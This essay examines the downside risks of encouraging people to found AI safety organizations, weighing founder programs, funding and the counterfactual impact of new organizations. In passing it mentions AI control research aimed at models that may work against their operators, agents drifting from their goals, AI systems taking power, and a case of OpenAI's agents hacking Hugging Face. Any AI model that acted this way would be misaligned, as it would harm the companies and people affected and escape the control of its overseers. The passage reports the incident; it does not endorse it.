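# Downside risks of encouraging people to found new AI safety organizations

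## What founder programs do and what counts as harm

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, through accidents or because the systems act against the wishes of the people who run them. People do this work at frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose models, as well as at universities, government institutes and small independent organizations. In recent years a number of nonprofits, investors and philanthropic funders have encouraged people to found more of these independent organizations. People in the field disagree about whether this encouragement does good on balance, partly because they differ on what counts as harm.

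### AI safety organizations

There are several kinds of AI safety organization. Research groups look for ways to make AI systems easier to understand or control. Testing companies run evaluations, which are structured trials of what a model can do and whether it behaves as its developer intended. Policy and advocacy groups press governments and companies for rules, and training programs bring new people into the field.

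The eleven organizations in the first cohort of Catalyze Impact, a nonprofit that helps people found AI safety organizations, illustrate the range of projects that founder programs support. Luthien, in Seattle, wanted to turn research on "AI control" (restraining a model on the assumption that it may be working against its operators) into software that companies could use. Anchor Research planned to run AI agents for days or weeks to see whether they drift from their goals in ways that short tests would miss. TamperSec was building a box that fits around AI hardware in existing servers and deletes a secret key if someone tampers with it. More Light offered legal and security help to insiders who speak up against AI companies. Netholabs records brain activity in mice as a step towards emulating whole brains, which takes a longer argument to connect to AI safety.

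Most of these were very small. Catalyze's announcement listed a single founder for at least seven of the eleven. Anchor Research was looking to raise $50,000 to $200,000, and More Light wanted around $700,000 to cover its first year.

### What the programs offer

A founder program is any organized effort to get people to start organizations, whether an incubator, accelerator, fellowship or residency. Incubators begin earliest, before an organization exists, and help people find an idea, a co-founder and first funding. Catalyze Impact's *AI Safety Incubation Program Applications Open* describes a typical offer. Participants could test how well they worked with possible co-founders, get advice from mentors, meet donors and investors, ask for a living stipend, and join a network of other founders in London.

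Six programs come up most often in discussions of the subject:

- Catalyze Impact ran its pilot in London in the winter of 2024–25, with eleven organizations from over 200 applicants. In autumn 2025 it was hiring staff and planned several programs a year from 2026.
- Halcyon Futures is a nonprofit with a venture capital fund attached. It makes grants, invests, and incubates new projects in AI security. It was still active in 2026, and MATS's *Ross Matican & Mike McCormick (Halcyon Futures)* offers places under two of its staff to trainees of MATS, a research training program.
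- Seldon Lab runs an accelerator in San Francisco for startups in AI security and assurance. Seldon Lab scheduled its second batch for January to April 2026, and Seldon Lab announced six teams for the closing presentation on April 16.
- Constellation, a research center in Berkeley, used to run an incubator that also took people without an idea. Constellation now offers a Founders Residency instead: six months of desks, advice and introductions for three to six teams that have already settled on what to build. The next cohort starts in January 2027.
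- Entrepreneurs First, a startup investor, ran a program called def/acc, short for "defensive acceleration", meaning the building of technology that protects against large threats. Clifford (2024), in *Introducing def/acc at EF*, set out the plan for a London cohort that September. The program seems to have ended. Clifford now describes it as something he ran in 2024, and Entrepreneurs First had no def/acc among its open programs in September 2026.
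- 5050 AI is a free 13-week course for researchers who want to found AI safety startups. Fifty Years, the venture capital firm behind it, ran a cohort in autumn 2025, and Fifty Years' *Build an Aligned AI Future* gave March 2026 as the start of the next one.

The programs' terms differ. Constellation and 5050 take no equity. Constellation also gives no money itself, but it will introduce teams to funders who make grants of $250,000 and up. Def/acc paid a stipend for twelve weeks, after which Entrepreneurs First could buy 8 percent of the company for $125,000 and invest another $125,000 that would later convert into shares. An investor on those terms does well when the company grows, whether or not it makes AI safer. LessWrong's *AI Safety and Entrepreneurship*, a list that members of the online forum maintain, sets def/acc apart from the other programs because def/acc's startups might include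 makers of autonomous weapons or diagnostic software, which may do nothing to reduce extinction risk.

Newer efforts have joined these six, though an earlier one, the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project, has disappeared. *Project Tailwind*, run by the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, is a public call for founders, with talent scouts, pitch days and a bounty for anyone who refers a successful founder. BlueDot Impact's *Incubator Week* lets pairs of friends try founding for five days, with up to $200,000 in grants at the end. MATS added a founder track in autumn 2026, and Surplus, a twelve-week incubator for software startups, planned a cohort for July. Encouragement now reaches people who had not considered founding anything, and this worries critics most.

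### Harm and the counterfactual

Most new ventures can fail without hurting anyone but their founders and backers. *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, argues that attempts to do good often risk making things worse. It contrasts them with writing a novel that no publisher wants, which at worst wastes some of the writer's time.

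Downside risk is the chance that a project leaves the world worse off than if nobody had started it (the counterfactual). A project can therefore do visible good and still be net-negative, meaning it does more harm than good overall.

80,000 Hours illustrates this with a first-year medical student who finds a badly injured pedestrian, announces that they know first aid, and starts helping. A passer-by who was about to call an ambulance doesn't, because someone has taken charge. The student's help is better than none, but worse than the care an experienced doctor might have given, and nobody on the street can see that the student has made things worse. However, the guide adds that the ambulance is now free to go to someone else, perhaps someone in greater need.

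Both parts of the example apply to organizations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two researchers would do 10 units of useful work a year at an established group but do 6 at the organization they found instead. Their annual report will show 6 units of good work, but the net effect is a loss of 4. If the established group fills their posts with people who do 7 units there and would otherwise have done nothing useful, the net effect is a gain of 3. Whether the net effect is positive or negative therefore depends on how much useful work the replacements add, which the new organization never observes.

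A new organization can disappoint in three ways. First, it may fail harmlessly. The founders spend half a year on an idea, find that it doesn't work, and go back to other jobs. They could have spent that time on something else, but the loss is small and they may have learned something.

More seriously, an organization may use up people and money that would have done more good elsewhere, even if it looks successful, with a full payroll and a steady flow of papers. According to 80,000 Hours, the risk grows when founders are unusually good at selling their project or exaggerate its impact, when donors and employees can't tell which projects are best, and when the money and people would otherwise have been put to good use. Two speakers at EA Global (2018), an effective altruism conference, gave the example of Intentional Insights, an outreach group whose "spammy marketing" took up a lot of time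 from senior staff at larger organizations, who were trying to talk it out of doing harm. One of the speakers said that a project that has to raise money and hire staff gets a sanity check from everyone it asks. The other replied that this check is weaker for founders who can persuade people to back them when they shouldn't. Founder programs introduce people to funders and often coach them in how to pitch, so the programs could slightly weaken the check unless their own judgement of projects is good enough to replace it.

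Finally, an organization can make the problem itself worse. A common example from outside AI is Scared Straight, a program meant to reduce crime that researchers found had increased it. An AI safety organization might build a product that speeds up the development of dangerous systems, publicize information that helps people misuse AI, or discredit everyone else who works on the problem. This can happen even in a field whose members generally have good judgment, because the actor who most overestimates an action's value is the one who takes it, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

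Most failed startups probably do little harm. This point in defense of founder programs covers only the harmless failures, and doesn't address the organizations that survive, which are harder cases.

### Fragile fields

How much damage one organization can do depends on the field it enters. A fragile field is a young one with poor feedback and no settled reputation, in which one actor's mistakes can set back everyone. 80,000 Hours expects unintended harm to concentrate where one or more of these conditions hold:

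- The field has no established reputation or direction.
- Feedback is bad, so people can't tell whether they are succeeding.
- Experts have reached no consensus, the problem is hard to measure, and outsiders judge it by the people involved.
- The field is in conflict with another group, which could use one member's mistakes against all of them.
- Uncovering or spreading sensitive information can cause harm.
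- Things are already going unexpectedly well, so that a random shock is more likely to hurt than to help.

Work to reduce the risk of human extinction can more easily do harm than work in global health, an enormous field that people generally accept as legitimate and where workers can often measure success. 80,000 Hours thinks that policy and strategy for transformative AI (AI powerful enough to remake society) might be the riskiest area it recommends, because people dispute the legitimacy of the problem, the field has yet to establish a reputation, success is hard to measure, and much of the work consists of coordinating groups whose interests conflict. The speakers at EA Global had also named AI policy as an area where it is much easier to do more harm than good. Neither source offers data for this. Both reason from the features of the field, and their reasoning seems sound, but it doesn't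 show how often the harm occurs.

It also applies unevenly. A company like TamperSec can pay outsiders to attack its hardware and find out within weeks whether the product works, but an advocacy group may never learn whether its campaign affected a law, or in which direction. The condition about things going unexpectedly well rests on regression to the mean, the tendency of unusual results to be followed by more ordinary ones. By the same reasoning, anyone who thinks AI safety is going unusually badly should expect a random shock to help more often than it hurts, and so has a reason to welcome more experiments.

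### Three claims that sound alike

When Catalyze Impact first proposed an incubator, for a pilot in 2024, it gave as its reason that AI safety has too few organizations and that this is a bottleneck. Joe Collman, replying to the proposal, pulled apart three claims that people often run together in this kind of argument:

1. A great world would have many more AI safety organizations.
2. If many new AI safety organizations start, the world is in a better place.
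3. Intervening to help new AI safety organizations start makes the world better.

Collman answered yes to the first and maybe to the other two. He thought the incubator was a good idea but expected it to be very hard to do well. He argued that a founder program is a bet on claim 3, and that claim 1 is a weak argument for it.

Paying people to open restaurants does not make a city rich, even though rich cities have many good restaurants. Similarly, the organizations in Collman's great world presumably exist because it also has plenty of experienced researchers with ideas of their own, people who can manage them, and funders who can tell good work from bad. A founder program adds organizations without necessarily adding any of these people, and it may use up the existing supply.

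Claim 2 is closer to what a program needs, but it leaves out who or what caused the organizations to start. In the notation statisticians use for causal questions, it concerns P(better | many start), the probability that things are better given that one *sees* many organizations starting. A program needs P(better | do(many start)), the probability that things are better given that someone *makes* many start. The two can differ a lot, because many organizations starting unprompted is partly a sign that able founders and good ideas were already there, and it is a weaker sign of this when they start because a program went looking for founders.

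Collman gave another reason to doubt claim 3 in particular. One organization can easily have a hundred times the impact of another, and impact can be negative. The most valuable organizations are probably among the hardest to create, so a program that makes founding a little easier for everybody will mostly add organizations that were already easy to create. Its value therefore depends much more on which organizations it helps than on how many.

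The argument in Coefficient Giving's call for founders has the same gap. It points out that aviation has certification authorities and incident investigators, medicine has trial regulators, and finance has auditors and deposit insurance, while AI until recently had nothing similar. This is a good argument for claim 1. But governments created most of those bodies, and the comparison doesn't show that recruiting founders will produce their equivalents for AI.

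None of this makes claim 3 false, and there is a little evidence for part of it. Participants in the pilot told Catalyze Impact that the program had either made their organization possible or sped up its progress by eleven months on average. These are their own estimates, and people who have just received help may overstate its effect. If the estimates are right, the program caused organizations to exist sooner. Whether that benefited the world depends on what those organizations go on to do and what their founders would have done otherwise.

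Views on encouraging people to found AI safety organizations fall broadly into three groups. Some people want to encourage many founders because, like EA Funds, they think a lot of philanthropic money is about to arrive in a field with too few organizations. Others oppose broad encouragement because they expect the additional organizations to be weaker on average and some to do lasting damage. A third group would back a few carefully chosen founders and supervise them closely, hoping to get the valuable organizations without the harmful ones.

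## The case for encouraging many more founders

The argument for encouraging many more founders starts with people who want to work on AI safety but can't find a job in it. In *There should be more AI safety orgs*, Hobbhahn (2023) wrote that existing organizations were rejecting many people who could do useful work, and weren't growing fast enough to hire them. He had recently founded Apollo Research, and told readers that the piece was "certainly biased". Two years later Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, added that the field gives founders too little credit and help. Funders have since done much of what both men asked for.

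### Unused talent

Hobbhahn would normally advise people to join an established group, learn from its senior people and help it grow rather than found a new organization. He thought AI safety in 2023 was an exception because so many good candidates had no organization to join. The applicants in Apollo's hiring round alone could probably have staffed a handful of new organizations.

Hobbhahn's best guess was that the field had between 2 and 20 times as many capable people as places for them. The lower figure includes people who could contribute within a month of starting, and the higher one adds those who would need up to half a year and decent mentoring. He had no solid method for this estimate and relied on his impressions of the people Apollo, the training programs and the big AI companies were turning away. He kept the underlying numbers private.

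Hobbhahn also estimated how fast the field should grow. If making advanced AI safe is about as hard as the Manhattan Project (130,000 people) or the Apollo program (400,000), then a field of 100 to 500 full-time workers has to become roughly a thousand times larger. If transformative AI arrives around 2040, the field has to grow tenfold every five years. Hobbhahn expected it by 2033 or earlier and wanted tenfold growth every two years. He thought a handful of existing organizations could manage tenfold growth in four years, but probably not in two. He called this part of his argument fairly speculative. Its weakest step is the comparison with the two projects, since nobody knows whether 100,000 people could make advanced AI safe faster than 1,000 could.

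Hobbhahn argued that there was very little to lose by trying, even if more than half of the new organizations failed. Someone rejected by every existing safety group gives up no safety work by joining a new one, and might otherwise have taken a job making AI more capable. If the organization closes, its staff can apply elsewhere with more experience. He therefore wanted funders to offer a standard "starter package", for example $250,000 to $500,000 for five people for six months.

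He accepted that some new organizations might speed up AI and that funders should be careful about this, but he thought an organization with less than about $50 million probably couldn't train models close to the frontier. This only partly addresses the concern, because a small company can also speed up AI by selling to companies that train such models.

### What has changed since 2023

When Hobbhahn wrote, funders were giving AI safety high double-digit millions of dollars a year. The largest of them, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), today gives far more than that by itself. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in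 all of 2025.

Other sources of money have grown too. *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) reports that Longview, a philanthropic adviser, directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure. Hobbhahn expected government grants, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has made the first 60 awards from a fund for alignment research that now totals £27 million. Hobbhahn also pointed out that venture capitalists far outnumber donors. Transformer's *How profits can drive AI safety* makes the commercial case by comparing AI safety with cybersecurity, now a $300 billion industry.

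New founders can ask for much larger sums than Hobbhahn had in mind. Project Tailwind, Coefficient Giving's call for founders, offers up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organization at scale, as quoted in *Open Thread 451* (2026) on the blog Astral Codex Ten. The $2 million is four times the upper end of Hobbhahn's six-month package.

Much more funding may follow. All seven co-founders of Anthropic, a frontier AI company, have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026) valued those pledges at a combined $37.8 billion, assuming the company went public at its February 2026 valuation of $380 billion. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) reported in September that the next wave of funding depended on two stock market listings. Anthropic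 has since gone public, as Chen (2026) notes in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*. Chen also asks how much of this money would remain if AI company valuations crashed, which matters to anyone who founds an organization expecting to be funded by it.

There are also more organizations to fund. In late 2025 Kidd counted about 150 that promote AI safety. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has recommended grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025) that he struggled to find worthy applications in 2021, found plenty in 2024, and found even more in 2025. Many of these were growing beyond what the fund could support.

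This growth weakens one of Hobbhahn's premises. He described a field with more capable people than places for them, but Coefficient Giving now says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. Both could be right if most of the available people are beginners and the projects need experienced staff. But if experienced people are scarce, those who join a new organization will more often be leaving useful work, so the downside of trying is no longer minimal.

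Coefficient Giving particularly wants staff at frontier AI companies to consider founding safety organizations. Members of a company's safety team would give up safety work by leaving, but engineers who make models more capable would not.

### Why the field might undervalue founders

In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd (2025) argued that the shortage of founders has causes that money alone won't fix. He declared an "obvious" conflict of interest, as a founder and fieldbuilder, and called the post "hot takes with less substantiation than I'd like".

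Kidd's main argument was that a good researcher adds one person's research, while someone who starts a training program or a research group can add the work of dozens. He supported this with growth rates from MATS. Applications from prospective mentors were growing by a factor of 2.2 a year and applications from trainees by a factor of 1.8, but "deployed research talent" was growing by a factor of only 1.25. He wanted the field to become 10 to 100 times larger within eight years. At 1.25 a year, it would become only about six times larger. Tenfold growth would require a factor of about 1.33 a year, and hundredfold growth about 1.78, which is about the rate for trainee applications.

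These figures show that interest in MATS was growing faster than the supply of working researchers, but not why. The cause could be too few organizations to employ the trainees, too few places at MATS, or a growing share of applicants who aren't suited to the work. Kidd didn't define deployed talent or say which years the rates cover. One rate, growth of 1.8 times a year, comes to about sixfold in three years, which is hard to reconcile with the roughly twentyfold rise in MATS applications over three years that Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reported. The figures for mentors support Kidd's case better. MATS accepted every mentor who applied for summer 2022 but only 27 percent for winter 2026, so it wasn't short of people willing to mentor, whatever their quality.

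There is some separate evidence that fieldbuilding works. *Building the field of AI safety* reports that Coefficient Giving surveyed several hundred people in AI safety, and over 60 percent named a specific fieldbuilding project as one of the most important factors in choosing their path. Somebody had to found each of those projects. However, the survey reached only people who had entered the field, and some of them would probably have entered it anyway.

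Kidd also thought that the people most worried about AI are rarely those most inclined to start companies. Skeptical, cautious people who like theory readily worry about catastrophic risk, whereas founders have to win over investors and release unfinished products. If he is right, a field that waits for founders to come forward will get too few of them. He offered no data for this, though it fits the common observation that research groups have trouble finding managers among their researchers.

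Kidd also thinks status and pay draw ambitious people into research rather than founding organizations, because AI safety researchers tend to have more prestige, higher salaries and better access to offices and advisers. He noted that many of the field's successful founders, including Hobbhahn, work in research-heavy roles. This could mean that the field rewards only founders who do research, or equally that a research organization needs a founder who understands research. Neel Nanda, who researches interpretability (what goes on inside AI models), replied that founding is already fairly high-status once an organization has some momentum.

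Kidd's complaint about funders has better support. He wrote that grantmakers had sometimes deliberately held back young organizations, partly because they feared diluting the field. He said he didn't really understand that concern, because programs can keep their standards high. Ajeya Cotra, who ran technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy in 2023, had confirmed part of this in a reply to Hobbhahn. She set a higher bar for funding someone to start an organization than for funding the same person's training or career change, because seed grants often led to complications, especially with young and inexperienced founders. She was also the only person there working mainly on technical research grants, and had put off open calls because she couldn't have kept up with the applications.

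Coefficient Giving has since reversed much of this policy. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator, and the funder approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman's new institute 12 days after first speaking to him. But grantmakers are still scarce. A Coefficient Giving staff member wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance in the next several years, and that most of this depends on a tiny number of advisers who can vet projects and recruit founders. A newly hired grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year. Encouraging more people to found organizations will do little good if their proposals wait in a queue, or if overworked grantmakers approve them without much scrutiny.

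### Would someone else have founded it?

A commenter on Kidd's post argued that founders look even more valuable when you consider what would have happened without them. An employer who hires one good candidate could usually have hired another who was nearly as good, so the employee adds only the difference between the two. But without the founder, the organization and all its jobs might not exist.

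How much the founder adds depends on when someone else would have started something similar. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an organization does 20 units of useful work a year, and that its founder and staff would have done 12 elsewhere. The gain is 8 units a year until someone else would have filled the gap. That adds up to 40 units if filling it would have taken five years, but only 4 if it would have taken six months, in which case the founder might have done more good as an employee. The founder also shares the credit with the funder and the first staff, since the organization needed them too.

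The commenter's argument is therefore strongest for work that nobody else is about to do. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient Giving's AI governance and policy team, wrote in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (2025) that perhaps most activities that would improve the outcome of transformative AI have no significant project behind them. His examples include technology for verifying international AI treaties, better systems for reporting AI incidents, and policy work in countries the field has neglected. He blamed the gaps mainly on a lack of promising applications. If a large funder has wanted these things and nobody has applied, a capable founder who takes one on probably isn't displacing anyone.

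The case for more founders is weaker where several groups already do similar work. Another commenter told Kidd that founders should look for problems everyone else has missed, not start "the 5th evals company", and worried that incubators, investors and requests for feedback would all steer founders towards ideas that were already popular. Kidd answered that only three or four evaluation organizations of decent size existed to examine a large and changing set of models, so new ones could specialize in areas such as biological risks or how AI systems manipulate people. That is a fair defense of a fifth organization, but it doesn't support the claim that the work wouldn't exist without its founder. Hobbhahn's advice that new groups could spend their first year or so replicating other people's research has the same limitation, because a group that does this mostly trains its own members.

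The argument also changes when a funder does the recruiting. Muehlhauser described how his team decides what organization is missing, looks for a suitable founder, and persuades that person to take the money. If the first candidate declines, the team can approach another, so the founder's position becomes more like an employee's and the funder deserves more of the credit. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) did something similar when it hired Agustín Covarrubias to turn its existing support for AI safety groups into a separate organization. CEA had already chosen the project and might have hired someone else to lead it, though Covarrubias may have been much better than the alternative. The project became Kairos, a fieldbuilding organization, and in September 2026 he announced its new funding in *Kairos has raised $50M to build talent infrastructure for AI safety*.

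### Failed organizations and missing ones

Advocates of encouraging many founders expect most of the new organizations to fail. Nanda told Kidd that most attempts to found interpretability organizations seemed doomed. Kidd replied that many small startups, most of them doomed, are "what a functional startup ecosystem looks like", because nobody can reliably pick the successes in advance.

Encouraging many founders can do good overall even if most of their organizations fail. Suppose that twenty organizations start. Fourteen fail and waste 1 unit of useful work each, five do 5 units of good each, and one does 100. The net result is 111 units of good, and a funder who backed only the five safest-looking proposals might have missed the organization that did 100. But a single organization that did 111 units of harm would cancel all of it. A commenter named Cleo objected to Kidd that investors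 can gamble on many startups because they can't lose more than they invest, whereas the harm an AI safety organization can do has no such limit. Kidd thought significant harm was hard to cause, since so many people are already working to make AI more powerful that one more startup rarely changes much. His main exceptions were a new frontier AI company and a "toxic" advocacy group.

Some apparent failures also recover. By 2023, Redwood Research, a technical safety group, had expanded fairly quickly and then shrunk again, and critics had attacked its record. Hobbhahn still considered it mostly a success because it had trained talented researchers. Coefficient Giving's staff recently recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years, and Redwood's chief scientist helped investigate how OpenAI's agents came to hack the AI company Hugging Face. A funder who had given up on Redwood in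 2023 would have missed valuable later work, though one recovery doesn't show how often struggling organizations recover.

The harm from too much caution is easy to overlook. A funder who backs a bad organization usually hears about it and may take some of the blame, but when a funder turns away a good founder, hardly anyone learns what the organization would have done. Funders who learn mostly from their visible mistakes will therefore tend to become too cautious. Muehlhauser's list of gaps is the best available evidence of this harm, though some of the gaps may exist because nobody yet knows how to do the work.

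Caution also does more harm if time is short. If transformative AI arrives within a few years, an organization that takes two years to become useful has to start almost immediately. Coefficient Giving argues that organizations need time to hire, expand and make plans, so money they receive now is worth more than money that arrives in two years. In *Resources for starting and growing an AI safety org*, Robertson, Elverlin and colleagues (2026) likewise say that a lack of organizations is at least part of what holds the field back. They built an online guide for founders largely at Kidd's suggestion, so their view isn't entirely independent of his.

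## The case against encouraging founders broadly

Most people who oppose encouraging founders broadly still want AI safety to have more good founders. In the discussion under Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders*, Neel Nanda was excited by that prospect, and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought many more people should start organizations. But Nanda didn't want anyone to promote founding loudly to junior people, and Habryka found Kidd's arguments weak. Habryka wrote that if the aim were only to grow the field, people could join large employers such as Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which can take in plenty of talent. He wants new organizations when their founders understand the problem well.

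The disagreement is therefore about the extra people that a podcast, a career guide or an open call would bring in. Kidd estimates that about 10 percent of MATS alumni have founded something, although he did little to encourage them beyond a short talk in each program and an offer to chat. He expects most were already interested. If so, determined founders need little encouragement, and a bigger campaign will mostly reach people with less experience or less interest in founding. Some of those people might still be good at it, and Kidd thinks the field needlessly discourages researchers who could become great founders with practice.

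### Unequal payoffs

Investors do well to back founders who take big risks, as long as the startups don't all fail for the same reason. But Cleo pointed out to Kidd that there is no limit to the harm a safety organization can do, and concluded that AI safety founders should avoid risk.

Suppose an investor puts 1 unit into each of ten startups. One gains 30 and the other nine lose 1 each, so the investor ends up 21 ahead. Now suppose the ten are AI safety organizations and the units measure good done. If one of the nine failures does 30 units of harm instead of losing 1, the total is 30 − 8 − 30, or −8. An investor's accounts might never show that harm, because it falls on other people.

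Backing more organizations makes the overall result more predictable, but if organizations do harm on average, a hundred will do more harm than ten. The outcome depends on how often serious harm happens. With the same numbers, if one organization in ten succeeds, the portfolio breaks even when about one in fourteen does 30 units of harm. Below that rate, encouraging many founders does good overall, even though some cause damage.

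Nobody has measured the real rate, which Kidd expects to be low. He also told Cleo that even if founders should avoid risk, the field should do more for the "relatively few competent founder-types" who are deeply interested. This proposal is much narrower than the one in his post, and most of his critics could probably accept it.

A funder can also try to limit the harm any one project can do. *Assessment of AI safety agendas* recommends making many bets while capping the possible damage from each, and considering uncertainty about whether a project helps or hurts when assessing it. Harm is easier to limit in some projects than in others, since a group that teaches a machine learning course can do less damage than one that drafts legislation.

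A commenter on *There should be more alignment driven startups* worried that many founders naively adopt the risk appetite of funders who manage a portfolio. A funder with fifty grants can wait for one success to make up for the failures, but a founder has only one organization and is responsible for whatever it does.

### Doubt about whether safety work helps

Unequal payoffs would matter less if people could tell in advance which projects would do harm. In June 2026 Elias Schmied published *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, which shows how many ways there are to get this wrong. He included only the risks he takes seriously himself:

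- Work on AI policy could produce bad regulation, political polarization or conflict between great powers. Concentrating control over AI makes authoritarian rule more likely, while spreading it out makes misuse more likely.
- Activists could turn people against the cause.
- Preventing AI systems from taking power could make it easier for a small group of humans to take power, which might be worse.
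- Attempts to control AI systems could create a hostile relationship with them. They could also wrong the systems themselves, if these turn out to have interests that matter morally.
- Misleading or useless research could make AI companies look safer than they are.
- As the field grows and becomes more professional, its members could become less honest and less careful in their reasoning.
- Safety research, recruitment and publicity could speed up AI progress. Schmied notes that AI safety activity contributed, to varying extents, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

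Schmied put the chance that AI safety has been net positive so far at "maybe 60%" and wasn't confident in that estimate. He worried that people in the field sound overconfident, which makes them too ready to act.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, has said that the odds of his own work doing good rather than harm were probably worse than 51 to 49. He still considers AI safety a great cause and is excited to work in it, but he thinks people will always tend to overestimate how reliably good their actions are. He also pointed out that almost any work on AI has some effect on policy, where it is easy to push in the wrong direction. Even technical research affects policy, because it changes how hard the problem looks to policymakers.

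With odds this close, choosing the right organizations matters far more than having many of them. Suppose every organization does either 1 unit of good or 1 unit of harm. At 51 to 49, the average organization adds 0.02 units, so a hundred of them add 2. If better selection raised the chance of doing good to 60 percent, the average would be 0.2, and ten organizations would add as much as the hundred. But Karnofsky's remark suggests that selecting this well is very hard, and Habryka expects it to get harder as growth attracts applicants who game the selection.

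The main reply is that these doubts apply to nearly all AI safety work, including work at established organizations. Someone who isn't sure whether a new evaluation company will help should have similar doubts about the existing ones. This reply is fair for most of Schmied's list, but the risks from growth and recruitment increase as programs bring in more founders.

### Missing feedback

An ordinary startup that builds something useless closes because customers don't buy it, but a nonprofit that does useless safety research can carry on for as long as its funders like the work. One of Kidd's commenters said that funders, AI companies and prestige in the San Francisco Bay Area guide such nonprofits in place of a market.

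One commenter thought that founders who mainly want to build big organizations would drift towards whatever AI companies need or endorse. Many of the best safety researchers work at those companies, the commenter argued, so the work the companies value carries the most prestige. Anyone who wanted to build something large also needed money from Open Philanthropy, whose outlook the commenter considered close to Anthropic's. The commenter had more faith in "reluctant founders", researchers who start a team because they see work that needs doing and can't do it all themselves. Kidd's proposals, which included podcasts about founders and networking events, seemed to the commenter unlikely to attract them.

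AI safety has more funders now than when the commenter wrote this. But much of the new money is likely to come from Anthropic's founders and staff, which could tie the field more closely to the company.

Kidd agreed that people can easily focus too much on the most popular research. He said MATS guards against this by choosing some mentors for their unusual views, putting people who disagree on its selection committee, and requiring people to declare conflicts of interest. With these practices in place, he expects the problem to shrink as the field grows and becomes more varied. This seems right only if the new organizations answer to different people, because groups that all apply to the same grantmaker have much the same incentives, however many there are.

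Another possible remedy is to charge for the work. In *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, a conversation with Habryka about the Surplus incubator, Chen argued that many for-profit companies get more feedback from reality than nonprofits because they have to earn revenue. He suggested that a career-advice group like 80,000 Hours could charge employers for each person it places. Habryka pointed out that the most useful job might not be the one that pays the adviser the most. Chen agreed that such a group could end up always sending people to frontier AI companies.

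Founders learn from sales what customers will pay for, which may be quite different from what makes AI safer. The two differ most when the customers are AI companies. Habryka expects many young people encouraged to start an "AI safety" organization will end up selling these companies RL environments, the simulated tasks used to train models.

Some safety work gets quick feedback without a market. Habryka said he can see within weeks how a change to LessWrong affects what people read, whereas a researcher may publish a report only every six months to two years. The lack of feedback is therefore a stronger reason for caution about new research groups than about new tools and services.

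### What founders need to know first

Without good feedback, an organization depends heavily on its founder's judgement. Nanda wrote that founders constantly face very hard questions, have no mentor to defer to, and often don't find out when they get an answer wrong. He generally recommends getting some experience in the field before founding an organization. He struggled to think of one that had gone well without at least one highly experienced co-founder.

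Habryka similarly argued that AI safety founders need a good understanding of the problem from the start, because they may not find out if they have misunderstood it, whereas software founders soon find out if they have misunderstood their customers. He wants prospective founders to demonstrate this understanding by publishing their ideas, or else to spend a substantial period learning from someone who has done so.

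Kidd thinks that founding, like research, is best learned by doing. He reminded Nanda that Nanda had little mentoring experience and relatively few papers when MATS first approached him about becoming a mentor, and had since become one of the most influential mentors in the field. Kidd agreed that strong researchers should found research organizations, but thought people could more easily learn on the job in training, advocacy and product companies, since plenty of people just out of college found profitable businesses. Another commenter replied that advocates also need to know what they are advocating and why. Kidd's examples of successful fieldbuilders, including himself, had all done similar work before.

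There is little evidence on how much experience helps. When someone asked whether Apollo Research had anyone highly experienced when it started, one reply named its chief operating officer, Chris Akin, who joined shortly after the start. Another commenter found no earlier AI safety work on his LinkedIn profile, so whether Apollo supports Nanda's rule depends on what kind of experience counts. Nanda was also recalling organizations that had gone well. Measuring how much experience helps would require counting the experienced founders whose organizations went badly too.

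Habryka applies the same standard to people who run incubators. He told Chen that he had advised perhaps two dozen people not to start one, usually because they had never produced valuable work of the kind they wanted to incubate. He thinks people should first build at least one such project, as Y Combinator's founders did. He was tentatively excited about Surplus because Chen had built software for the field. But he feared that it would produce some people who would make the world a lot worse and then resist open discussion of the harm they had done.

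Habryka's rule is useful to funders because it is easy to check. But it tests only whether someone has built a similar project before, and that project may have done harm.

### Copies of existing organizations

Kidd advised would-be founders to apply to an incubator, write a one-page pitch, show it to people, answer funders' calls for proposals and, if they have a plausible route to revenue, talk to investors. The commenter who warned him about a "5th evals company" argued that these steps won't uncover neglected work, which usually goes undone because people haven't noticed it needs doing. A one-page pitch also favors familiar ideas, because reviewers already know what an evaluation company does, while someone proposing a new kind of institution has to explain why anyone needs it.

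A commenter named Jeremy argued that when people try to help others do useful work, those they help often slip from the right problem to an easier one that doesn't matter, and that this happens especially often with founders of new organizations. Jeremy accused MATS of making the same shift by dropping mentors who worked on what Jeremy considered the real problems. Kidd replied that this referred to two mentors and that MATS had made a difficult decision with advice from a committee of experts. Jeremy later called MATS the most impressively well-run organization they had come across, but still thought its leaders should defend their choice of research themselves instead of relying on a committee.

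Kidd defended pitches, saying that feedback on them can reveal gaps as well as hide them. Many funders and founders already have long lists of projects they want someone to start, and Muehlhauser has published one for Coefficient Giving. A founder program can direct people to the gaps on such a list. Gaps that no funder has noticed are harder to fill, because a program would have to back ideas its reviewers don't yet find convincing, which makes it easier for bad projects to get through.

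An organization that duplicates an existing one usually does little direct harm. Kidd said he wouldn't worry if the field had twice as many organizations like Apollo or MATS, and that competition can be good. The main downside is that the new organization uses staff and money that could have gone to neglected work. Duplication is therefore a reason to expect less benefit from founder programs, but only a weak reason to expect serious damage.

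### When persuasion backfires

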